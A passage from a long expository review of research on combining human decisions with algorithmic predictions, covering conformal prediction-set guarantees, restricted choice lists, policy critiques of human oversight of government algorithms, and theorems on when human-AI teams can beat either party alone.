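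Stricter limits require more data. A harm limit of 10% requires at least 9 past cases in which the doctor's list included the correct answer, and a limit of 1% requires 99. With fewer cases, the rule keeps everything she proposes. The recovery requirement depends on cases in which her list missed the correct answer, which are rarest for the best doctors. A doctor whose lists include the correct answer 95% of the time provides only five such cases per hundred.

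### When the final list is worse than the human's own

Neither limit ensures that the final list contains the truth more often than the doctor's own list did. If her lists contain it in a share p of cases, the final lists contain it in at least

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)(1 − δ).

| Doctor's own lists | Final lists, ε = 10%, δ = 25% | Final lists, ε = 2%, δ = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 89% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
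| 95% | 89% | 97% |

With a harm limit of 10%, a doctor at 80% gains seven points, while a doctor at 95% may lose nearly six. This loss is expected in the example because, with 19 and 7 past cases and no tied scores, the average rates are exactly 90% and 75%.

The guaranteed figure is at least as high as the doctor's own if p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)(1 − δ) ≥ p, which simplifies to

(1 − p)(1 − δ) ≥ pε.

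The left side is the share of cases where the algorithm supplies a correct answer she missed, and the right side is the share where it removes one she had. Solving for p gives p ≤ (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + ε), which is 0.75/0.85, or about 88%, in the example. For a doctor at 95%, ε could be at most 3.9%. A hospital therefore needs some idea of how good its doctors are before it chooses the limits, even though the limits hold for any doctor.

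A hospital might still accept some loss if its doctors write long lists and shorter ones would save time. If it wants no loss, it can set ε to zero, so that the algorithm adds diagnoses but never removes any.

In their experiments, Noorani and colleagues set a stricter harm limit, ε, where the human was more accurate. One test used noisy photographs of everyday objects and animals. For the noisiest photographs, the human sets contained the right label 80% of the time, with two labels each. With ε at 5%, the combined sets contained it 90% of the time with an average of 1.49 labels, while the program alone needed 1.65 labels to do as well. For clearer photographs, the human sets were already at 96%, so the researchers set ε at 1%, and the combined sets reached 98%. With ε at 5%, they could have guaranteed only about 94%, less than the human achieved alone.

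A medical test shows how much the program matters. The human sets named one diagnosis and were right 71% of the time. Combined with GPT-5, they held the truth 91% of the time with an average of 1.59 diagnoses. Combined with the weaker GPT-4o, they reached 90%, but with 2.84 diagnoses. (GPT-4o working alone needed 4.64 diagnoses to reach 88%.)

No individual proposed a set in any of these tests. The researchers built the photograph sets by pooling several people's answers, and the medical sets came from a rule-based program run on synthetic patients. In a third test, on crime rates, they simulated the human by adding noise to the true values. The results support the mathematics, but they don't show how doctors react when a program edits their lists.

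### When people adapt to the algorithm

The calibration assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, including in how the doctor draws up her lists. But the algorithm gives her a reason to change how she does this. Over time, she may learn which patients it handles well and propose longer or shorter lists accordingly. Noorani and colleagues call this "Human-to-AI Adaptation."

Suppose that a doctor's lists include the true diagnosis for 80 of 100 patients. The algorithm keeps it for 72 of them and adds it for 15 of the other 20, so the final lists include it for 87. The doctor then notices that the algorithm adds likely diagnoses, and she stops listing the less likely ones. Suppose these include the true diagnoses for 20 of the 72 patients, each given a probability between 6% and 30% by the program. The algorithm had kept these diagnoses only because she proposed them, and it will not add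 them now. The final lists now include the true diagnosis for 67 patients, fewer than the 80 her own lists used to cover. The recovery rate has fallen from 75% to 38% (15 of 40), although the patients, program and thresholds are the same.

The online version of the method adjusts the thresholds after every case. If the doctor's list included the correct answer and the final list dropped it, b rises by η(1 − ε), where η is a step size that the developer chooses. If the final list kept it, b falls by ηε. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, b rises by 0.045 when the answer is dropped and falls by 0.005 when it is kept, so b stays level only if the final list keeps the answer nine times for every time it drops it. The method adjusts the threshold a in the same way after cases in which the doctor's list lacked the correct answer.

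This works without any assumption about the patients or the doctor, who may change her habits as often as she likes. After N cases in which she had the truth, the share that the algorithm lost differs from ε by at most

(1 + η × max(ε, 1 − ε)) / (ηN).

In the example, the bound is 2 percentage points after 1,000 such cases, but after 100 it is 21 points, which makes it almost useless. A larger step tightens the bound but makes the lists swing between long and short.

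The online guarantee is also weaker because it limits a running average and gives no probability for the next patient. If the algorithm removes the correct diagnosis in a run of cases, it then produces longer lists, which helps only later patients. The algorithm also needs to learn the correct answer after every case. A hospital often learns the diagnosis eventually, but a court never finds out whether a defendant it detained would have reoffended.

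When Noorani and colleagues switched the human sets from two labels to three, or moved from younger to older patients, online thresholds kept the error rates near their targets, while with fixed thresholds the rates moved away from them. The researchers scripted these changes, so the tests did not include anyone adapting to the algorithm on their own.

### Limits on a whole conversation

People often consult an AI system over several exchanges, and each reply can affect what they propose next, so they may adapt within a single case. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the online method to such conversations. In each round, the person proposes a set and writes a message, and the algorithm replies with its own set and message. The person decides when to stop.

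In a conversation, it is less clear when the person "has" the truth, so the user chooses a rule to define this. The harm limit might protect a diagnosis that is on the person's latest list, one they have named twice in a row, or one they have ever named. A case counts as an error if the algorithm leaves out the truth in any round where the rule applies. After T cases, the share of errors is at most ε + (1 + η)/(ηT). The same bound, with δ in place of ε, applies to the recovery requirement.

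These shares are out of all cases, whereas the 2025 limits counted only cases in which the human had the truth, or only those in which she lacked it. The difference can be large. If the human has the truth in 20% of cases, a harm limit of 5% of all cases allows the algorithm to lose it in a quarter of the cases in which she has it. If she lacks the truth in 40% of cases, even an algorithm that never helps her meets a recovery limit of 50% of all cases.

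The researchers first tested the method on simulated medical dialogues. GPT-4o-mini played a physician who knew the patient's age, sex and first symptoms, and DeepSeek-Chat played an assistant that had other clinical evidence. The physician always kept two diagnoses and could talk for up to six rounds. The error rates settled near their targets. When the researchers allowed more harm, the physician dropped correct diagnoses more often, and when they tightened the recovery requirement, it found more of those it had missed. But the physician's instructions said "DO NOT stubbornly repeat your previous answer" and described the assistant's suggestions as informed by evidence, so its willingness to follow them is a poor guide to how real physicians would respond.

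The second test used 50 people recruited online, who completed 20 trials each. A participant saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many triangles, squares or stars it contained, giving three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant that had seen a very noisy copy of the picture then showed its own set. The participant got another half-second look, revised the guess, saw a second set and gave a final answer. The researchers assigned participants at random to three versions of the algorithm:

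- Version A had a harm limit of 5% and a recovery limit of 50%.
- Version B had a looser harm limit of 30% and the same recovery limit.
- Version C had the same harm limit as A and a looser recovery limit of 70%.

Participants gave up a correct guess more often with version B than with A, and corrected a wrong one less often with C than with A. The figures below are for version A, then version B.

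| | Algorithm included the truth | Algorithm left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who started with the truth and gave it up (version A) | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Participants who started without the truth and found it (version B) | 35.8% | 6.4% |

Some of the difference within each row may arise because the algorithm is more likely to leave out the correct answer on hard pictures, where people are also more likely to make mistakes. The 35.3% also rests on few trials, since a 5% limit allows only about 17 errors in each version's roughly 330 interactions. Comparisons between versions avoid the problem of hard pictures, but they are imprecise because each version had only about 17 people. Together, the results make it plausible that limiting the algorithm's errors improves people's answers somewhat.

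### What the person does with the list

The most informative figure in the table is 35.8%, the share of participants who finished with the true count when the algorithm supplied one they had missed. In the other trials of this kind, the algorithm met the recovery requirement but the final answer was still wrong.

The main weakness of this approach is that the guarantee covers only the set the person sees, and she can still choose wrongly from it. In the medical test, 71% was the accuracy of a single diagnosis, while 91% was the chance that a list included the correct diagnosis, which a doctor would still have had to pick out. The 20-point difference is therefore not a gain in diagnostic accuracy.

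How well people pick depends on how they use the set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two imaginary users: an expert verifier who recognises the correct answer whenever it is in the set, and a random guesser who picks any item. Suppose one system always shows two items and includes the correct answer 90% of the time, while another shows five and includes it 95% of the time. The second system has the stronger guarantee by the usual measure, and the expert is right more often with it, 95% of the time instead of 90%. But the guesser is right only 19% of the time with the second system, compared with 45% with the first.

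Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe a "murky relationship" between these guarantees and what decision-makers want. A doctor given sets that contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time still doesn't know which diagnosis in a set is most likely, or whether the missed 10% are colds or heart attacks. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) treats the step from set to decision as a separate problem and looks for the rule with the smallest expected loss in the worst case that the guarantee allows. The final decision would also have a guarantee, but only if the person followed the rule.

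### Making the person choose from the set

Straitouri and colleagues proposed a stricter design in 2022, in which the algorithm produces a set of possible answers and the person must choose from it. The person no longer has to judge when to trust the algorithm. They are certain to be wrong if the set omits the correct answer, but the calibration controls how often that happens. When the set includes the correct answer, they have fewer wrong answers to choose from.

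The developer estimates the benefit of narrowing people's choices from the mistakes they make unaided. Take a doctor who, when the patient has pneumonia, says pneumonia 60% of the time, bronchitis 30% and flu 10%. If the set of diagnoses she can choose from leaves out only bronchitis, the model predicts that she will be right 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1) = 86% of the time. Shorter sets help her more often but also leave out the correct diagnosis more often, so the developer looks for the length at which she is right most often.

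Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested the design on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 predictions about noisy photographs with 16 possible labels. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the program 84.8%. Participants who had to choose from the set did better than those who could also select "Other" and name any label, across the whole range of competitive settings.

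The argument from extra information implies that the "Other" option could never make an ideal decision-maker do worse. These participants did worse with it, which suggests that they often chose a label outside the set when they should have chosen one inside it. They were also less accurate than the program and had no information that it lacked, and nobody was harmed by a wrong label. A specialist who knows things that the program does not could lose more by being restricted to the set.

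*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to a series of linked decisions. In the study, 1,600 participants played a game in which they fought a spreading wildfire, and the program limited which burning tiles they could choose at each step. A single setting determined how much choice they had, from one tile to all of them. At the best setting, people scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the program. The researchers found that setting by testing different values on players, so the design still requires studying how people behave.

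### The harm that a closed list causes

A closed list can remove the correct answer when the person would have chosen it unaided. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to estimate this counterfactual harm before anyone uses the system. Suppose doctors working alone diagnosed 100 patients and got 76 right. The developer works out which set of diagnoses the algorithm would have shown for each patient. If the set would have left out the correct diagnosis for 5 of those 76, the doctors would certainly have got those 5 wrong by choosing from it.

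The 5% limit on harm depends on how people react to shorter lists. It holds if a person who finds the truth on a long list would always find it on a shorter one that still contains it. No experiment can verify this, because nobody can make the same decision afresh with both lists. A weaker assumption, that people are on average no worse with the shorter list, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm. If the lists contained the truth for 20 of the 24 patients whom doctors got wrong, the harm could be anywhere from 5% to 25%. In the researchers' own experiments, this range was often wide.

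Under the stronger assumption, a developer can also cap the harm. With 99 past cases and a cap of 5%, she needs (harmed cases + 1)/100 ≤ 0.05, so she uses sets large enough that no more than 4 of the 99 would have been harmed. On the noisy photographs, every system that removed any options caused some harm, and the most accurate ones exceeded a cap of 1%. A hospital that adopted the most accurate system would therefore accept that some patients get a wrong diagnosis because the doctor could not enter the right one.

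An open list does less harm in this respect. In the counting experiment, about two thirds of the participants who started with the correct answer kept it even when the algorithm left it out, whereas a closed list would have forced all of them to give it up. A closed list stops people from ignoring good advice, but also from resisting bad advice, and which effect matters more depends on how well they can tell the two apart.

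Article 14 of the AI Act also poses a legal difficulty, because it will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard its output, which someone confined to a list cannot do. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues accept that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, as a pilot can. But she would then have to recognise those circumstances, so she would again need to judge when to trust the algorithm.

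## The view that institutions, not individual overseers, must carry the guarantee

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that governments should stop relying on individual overseers to recognise when an algorithm is wrong. It proposes requiring agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that their staff can oversee it.

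### The survey of oversight policies

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 are laws or bills and 8 are official guidance. The other 10 concern American risk tools used in criminal justice and child protection. He sorted all 41 by the principle each emphasises.

| What the document asks for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions, or rights for people subject to them | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
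| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

The counts are a poor measure of how many governments reached each view independently. Nine of the 20 documents in the first row are national laws that put the GDPR into effect, and several others imitate it.

### Why Green expects oversight to fail

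Limits on solely automated decisions do not apply to most of the controversial tools, because a human already makes the final decision. Read literally, they also permit token human involvement, which European guidelines warn against. Twelve of these policies let people demand human review afterwards, but a wrong decision can do harm while they wait for the outcome of the review.

Discretion helps only if people can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Green cites many experiments in which they could not, and adds that London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

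The policies that call for "meaningful" involvement don't define it, but they share the Dutch authority's main requirements: the power to overrule the algorithm, an understanding of it, and attention to all the relevant information. Judges already have the power to overrule, and Green argues that they often use it badly. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and people still rely too much on algorithms after training.

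Another, more general reason for his doubt is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

This reasoning is most convincing when the overseer has only the information the algorithm has. A manager who knows that an employee was at the dentist can notice the monitoring program's mistake without being a better forecaster than the program. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of their tool's errors. His survey is therefore good reason to demand evidence that oversight works in a particular setting, but it can't establish that oversight fails in every setting.

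### How oversight can protect a bad tool

A policy that asks people to do what they cannot do may be worse than no policy, because it makes a poor algorithm look safe. Some guidance treats a decision as automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often, so staff have to disagree regularly for their involvement to count. Green replies that if an agency trusts a tool only when people often override it, the agency should improve the tool or stop using it. This argument is weaker when the tool is good and staff can easily spot the rare exceptions.

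He finds the same problem in the *Loomis* judgment. The Wisconsin court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score. But a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

Human oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

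Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects to accounts that blame only them and leave out the people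 who designed the control room and ran the plant.

A caseworker in a benefits office can be in a similar position to a reactor operator. If she has five minutes per case and a score she cannot inspect, her signature makes her answerable for errors she had little chance of finding. Her managers, who could change the tool or the workload, then have less reason to do either.

### The input fallacy

Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, criticises regulators for judging an algorithm by its inputs. She studies automated credit pricing, where no human makes the decision. Traditional fair lending law focuses on which facts about a borrower the lender used. She argues that this no longer works because a machine-learning program can reconstruct a borrower's race from other data. Banning many more inputs could make predictions worse and deny credit to people whom lenders have long excluded. She demonstrates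 the problem with real mortgage applications and simulated default rates, and recommends that regulators test the prices an algorithm produces.

She applied the idea to human decision-makers in *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022), a short article for the European Corporate Governance Institute. Lawmakers require a person to decide, but then examine the algorithm as if it decided alone. Canada's directive, for example, requires agencies to test the automated system for bias. Washington's law requires error rates for the facial recognition service, though the officer who acts on a match also affects how many people police wrongly stop.

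In the earlier example from Gillis and colleagues, the group-blind tool would have passed such a test, though it left the human's bias intact, and a cautious regulator would have rejected the group-aware tool, which reduced that bias. Gillis concludes that impact assessments and monitoring should cover the algorithm and the human together.

### Green's two stages

In the first stage of Green's proposal, the agency writes a report that justifies the tool. Green would rule out some uses altogether, such as police facial recognition. For the rest, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the specific task, and its code and training data are open to inspection. The agency needs stronger evidence when the stakes are higher.

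| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans, with the algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it must also test them together. Developers first study laypeople using the tool in a laboratory, which is cheap and can reveal obvious problems. They then repeat the study with practitioners. The agency may adopt the tool only if these studies suggest that it improves decisions and that people can oversee it as intended. The agency also needs a plan for monitoring the tool after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

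In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green takes one model from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology after a public meeting. For state and federal agencies he suggests the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and has to respond to comments.

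A court that followed this plan with the tool from the running example would learn that its flags meet equalized odds. It would also learn how accurate judges are with and without the flags, and whether the judges' errors fall equally on the two groups.

The tests would have to be large, though. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time alone and 75% with the tool. By the standard formula, a study needs about 1,250 decisions with the tool and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Detecting a five-point change in the accuracy gap between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many. Both figures assume independent decisions, but one judge's decisions tend to resemble each other, so a real study would need more.

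If a study is inconclusive, Green's rule leaves the decision to humans alone. This is cautious about algorithms but holds existing practice to a lower standard. A court whose judges are right 60% of the time may keep relying on them without testing them, but must reject a tool that might have helped.

### Studying the whole bureaucracy

A combined test can still miss some effects of a tool. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, wants researchers to study the "algorithmic bureaucracy", meaning the organisation that sets goals, writes policies and decides cases, together with the people it affects. He thinks fairness is a property of this larger system, and that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

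Suppose a rural county has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and an urban county has 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Judges in both counties used to release half of each group. After a risk score is introduced, rural judges release 80% of each group and urban judges release 55%. No judge treats the groups differently, and the score may be unbiased. Yet across both counties, 75% of white defendants are now released, compared with 60% of Black defendants. The gap arises because the counties responded differently to the score, so only someone who looks at the whole court system will find it. Narayanan cites research that found a similar pattern in Kentucky.

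A wider view also gives an agency more options. Suppose a welfare agency can afford either 1,000 grants or 800 grants and a prediction model. If the model directs 90% of the 800 grants to the neediest people, 720 of those people get help. A simple rule that directs 75% of the 1,000 grants to them helps 750. Narayanan points to work showing that, under certain conditions, wider access does more good than better prediction. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this.

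He criticizes audits that test only for bias. Companies advertise that their hiring software has passed such audits, but as far as he knows, none has allowed independent tests of whether it identifies good workers. One program scored an applicant much higher when journalists added a bookshelf to the background of the applicant's video. A program that scored applicants at random would treat all groups alike on average, so it could pass a bias audit despite being useless.

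Narayanan values the discretion of front-line staff more than Green does. He notes that judges often depart from a risk score for moral reasons that its designers left out, such as a defendant's youth. Green would build the missing consideration into the algorithm, or stop using the algorithm if that cannot be done. But written rules can miss an exception. Narayanan describes a Facebook moderator who reported a picture with a caption that likened a Black child to a pet. Her manager would not remove it because no rule covered an insult made by combining a harmless image with harmless words.

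### Rules that require testing before use

In 2022, Green found no policy that required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use. The closest U.S. equivalent is now the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum that requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI. This category includes risk assessments in law enforcement and systems that control access to benefits. An agency that cannot adequately reduce the risks must stop using the system.

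The safeguards include testing before deployment that must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies had 365 days to document their compliance, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports, so the deadline passed in April 2026. Agencies must also disclose any waivers.

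A realistic simulation of a tool that advises officials would include those officials. An agency might instead run the tool on old records and assume that staff will use it sensibly. It is unclear whether any agency has tested its staff and a tool together to comply with the memorandum. The memorandum does not apply to state courts, where judges use scores such as COMPAS.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes state frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana that use inventories, impact assessments and human review. Spatola wants governments to test whether reviewers can still detect a system's errors after repeated exposure to it, because in his research people who had come to rely on a system missed even obvious errors. A short laboratory test would not reveal this, so a test before use has to last long enough for habits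 to form, or testing has to continue after the tool is in service.

The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply, and how to check compliance with them is unsettled. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers options from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a recruiter has a button for rejecting the software's ranking, but it takes an experiment to find out whether she presses it in the right cases. The Dutch data protection authority suggests planting errors to test this.

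### Objections to relying on institutions

Institutions fail too. At Three Mile Island, the managers skimped on testing and the regulator neglected valve maintenance. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly accused people of benefit fraud, often without a chance to appeal, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. A careless agency can harm everyone who applies, not just the people in one caseworker's files. Public approval protects people only partly, because a majority may vote for a tool whose errors fall on a minority.

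Institutional rules can also change with the government. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare the 2025 memorandum with the Biden administration's version of a year earlier. The new version gives bias less priority. It also drops many educational uses, such as software that detects cheating or influences admissions, from the list of systems presumed to be high-impact. The requirement to meet the minimum safeguards or stop survived, and Friedler and Selbst are more struck by this continuity than by the changes. (Friedler contributed to the earlier memorandum.)

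A second objection is that Green's proposal doesn't meet his own standard. He wants agencies to assume that human oversight fails unless they have evidence that it works, but he offers no comparable evidence for public review. He points to existing procedures without showing that they have led to better choices of technology, and concedes that getting the public to take part is still an unsolved problem. The bias audits in hiring show that an institutional check can become a formality, and Narayanan worries that the AI Act could produce "compliance theater". The first stage of Green's plan is easier to defend, because it would produce evidence about each tool even if the public ignored the report.

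The third objection is that a council's approval of a tool does nothing for the people who get a wrong decision from it. If a tool decides 10,000 benefit claims and is right about 98% of them, 200 people get the wrong decision. Narayanan distinguishes audits and public consultation, which mostly affect how a system is designed, from explanations and appeals, which help a person after a decision. Green says that governments should certainly not just remove human oversight, but one cell of his table allows decisions by the algorithm alone, and neither of his stages includes an appeal.

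Officials who are unlikely to spot an algorithm's errors in routine oversight may still catch them on appeal, because the claimant can explain why an address is missing or where a comma was misplaced. Checking a specific complaint is easier than searching hundreds of files for a mistake that may not be there. Narayanan notes that agencies resist protections like appeals because the staff they require reduce the savings that made automation attractive.

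## Can a person and an algorithm be combined so that the result is never worse?

These views disagree first about accuracy. According to the argument from extra information, a judge who knows how much a recommendation is worth can expect to do at least as well as the judge or the algorithm would alone, whichever is better. Green expects most overseers to do worse than that. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) conclude in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that almost nothing can be guaranteed without knowing how much the recommendation is worth, even if each party knows exactly how reliable its own predictions are.

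### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a human and an algorithm each give a calibrated probability that a defendant will reoffend. Either could decide alone by answering yes whenever its probability is above 50%. A combination rule turns both probabilities into a single yes or no, for example by averaging them or by following the more confident party, whose probability is further from 50%.

Peng and colleagues define two properties of such rules, for any number of parties:

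- A rule is *reliable* if it is right at least as often as the least accurate party in every possible collection of cases on which all the parties are calibrated. For two parties, this means accuracy(rule) ≥ min(accuracy(human), accuracy(algorithm)).
- A rule is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same party's answer, except possibly where another party's probability is exactly 0 or 1. (If the favoured party says exactly 50%, the rule may answer either way, but it must do so consistently.)

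According to the theorem, every reliable rule is non-collaborative. Any fixed rule that makes real use of both the person and the algorithm will therefore do worse than the weaker of them in some collection of cases. Reliability is a low standard, since it only requires doing no worse than the weaker party, whereas complementarity requires beating the stronger one.

Of the two collections of cases in the table, collection A shows the danger of trusting confidence, and collection B shows why reversing the rule doesn't remove it.

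| Human's probability | Algorithm's probability | Collection A (35 cases) | Collection B (65 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 3, all false | 18, all true |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 3, all false | 18, all true |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 27, all true | 2, all false |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2, all true | 27, all false |

In collection A, the human says 0.9 in 30 cases, of which 27 are true, and 0.4 in 5 cases, of which 2 are true. She is therefore calibrated, and so is the algorithm, which has the same figures. Deciding alone, she answers yes at 0.9 and no at 0.4, so she is right in 27 of the first group and 3 of the second, or 30 of the 35 cases. The algorithm is also right in 30.

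A rule that follows the more confident party uses the 0.9 rating whenever the two disagree, and is wrong all six times. It also answers no in the two cases that both parties rated 0.4, where the correct answer is yes, so it gets only 27 right. Averaging the two ratings gives 0.65 when the parties disagree, which leads to the same answers.

The rule fails because calibration is an average over all the predictions the other party might make. When the human predicts 0.9, she is right 90% of the time overall, but never when the algorithm predicts 0.4.

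A designer who saw this might answer no whenever the person and the algorithm disagree, a rule that does much worse than either of them alone in collection B, where both are again calibrated.

| Rule | Right in A, out of 35 | Right in B, out of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 30 | 45 |
| Algorithm alone | 30 | 45 |
| Follow the more confident party, or average | 27 | 63 |
| Answer no when they disagree, otherwise give the shared answer | 33 | 27 |

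Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing, for every rule that does not always follow the same party, a collection of cases on which the rule does worse than both the human and the algorithm. If a rule does not always follow the human, it contradicts her for some pair of probabilities. They build cases in which contradicting her is a mistake, so the rule does worse than the human and no better than the algorithm. They then do the same with the roles reversed and pool the two collections.

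The theorem shows that bad collections exist, but not how often real cases resemble them. It also applies only to yes-or-no answers that are either right or wrong. If the score is instead the squared distance between a party's probability and the truth, an average of their probabilities can never do worse than the worse party. In collection A, the average has a total squared error of 3.5, compared with 3.9 for each party, even though it gives fewer right answers. A lower squared error might be enough for a weather forecaster, who can report a probability, but a judge has to decide whether to detain or release the defendant.

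### When one party is certain

A calibrated party that says 0% or 100% is always right, whatever the other party knows. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest one safe arrangement, in which one party decides and the other steps in only to correct obvious errors. The caseworker who notices a misplaced comma in a fraud alert is an example.

A probability of 95% isn't enough, for the same reason that 0.9 wasn't enough in collection A. People who feel certain are also sometimes wrong. An agency can accept some wrong overrides, because in a yes-or-no decision overriding improves accuracy as long as more than half the overrides are right. But the agency can find out whether more than half are right only by comparing the overrides with what later turned out to be true, and the theorem assumes that nobody has done this.

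### Independent errors and joint records

Many methods combine predictions successfully, but Peng and colleagues find that they rely either on independent errors or on knowledge of how the parties' predictions relate to each other and to the truth.

Independence makes a jury useful. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. A human and an algorithm with independent evidence could multiply their odds. With a base rate of 50%, the human's probability estimate of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, and the algorithm's estimate of 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3. The product is 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%, so following the more confident party would be correct.

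People and algorithms often base their estimates on the same evidence. Suppose a blood test puts the odds of a disease at 4 to 1, and both the doctor and the algorithm rely on it. The right combined estimate is still 4 to 1, or 80%. A doctor who treats the algorithm's estimate as separate evidence gets 16 to 1, or 94%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake "correlation neglect". In its model, when the doctor's and the algorithm's information overlaps moderately, a weak algorithm makes such a doctor worse than she was alone, even though its estimates contain some new information. A stronger algorithm can add enough new information to outweigh the double counting.

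Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out how much overlap a forecaster can tolerate if she is unsure how good the AI is. She forecasts a number, which they score by squared error. Scale the outcomes to have a variance of 1, and let

- δ be the lowest covariance with the truth that she thinks the AI's forecasts might have,
- γ be the highest covariance that the two parties' errors might have,
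- u be the share of the variation in outcomes that her own forecasts leave unexplained.

Some use of the AI is then guaranteed to help only if γ < δu. If δ is 0.5 and she already explains 60% of the variation, γ must be below 0.2. If she explains 90%, it must be below 0.05, so a better forecaster can tolerate much less shared error. If the errors are independent or tend in opposite directions, any positive δ is enough. Byun and Wilder found that people's forecasts and language models' forecasts tended to err in the same direction. Asking a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

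Joint records can make even heavily correlated predictions useful. In collection A, they would show that a case is always false when the two parties disagree and always true when they agree, even if both think it unlikely. A rule based on these records would get all 35 cases in A right, including two that both parties got wrong. The same rule would get all 65 cases in collection B wrong, so the records are useful only if later cases follow the same pattern.

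However, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that, in its model, no method of combining the parties' predictions beats the better party once the correlation between their errors exceeds a critical level. Conversation may do more than a single exchange of probabilities. Noorani and colleagues point to protocols that let parties who see different facts about a case pool their information, but say it is "still unclear" how to guarantee higher average accuracy than either party achieves alone.

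### Conditions for complementarity

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, set out conditions under which combining a human and an algorithm does better than either alone. They divide cases into kinds, such as clear and blurred scans. For each kind, let h be the human's average error, a the algorithm's, and w the weight the human gives her own view. The combined error for that kind is (1 − w)a + wh.

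Complementarity is then impossible if one party does at least as well as the other on every kind of case, if both parties' errors are the same on every kind, or if the human always uses the same weight. If the algorithm is better on average, so that its average error A is no higher than the human's average error H, the combination beats both exactly when

(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h).

The covariance on the right is large when she relies on herself mainly where she does better than the algorithm. In one of Donahue and colleagues' examples, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The figures are each party's average error, in grades, for two equally common kinds of patient record.

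| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

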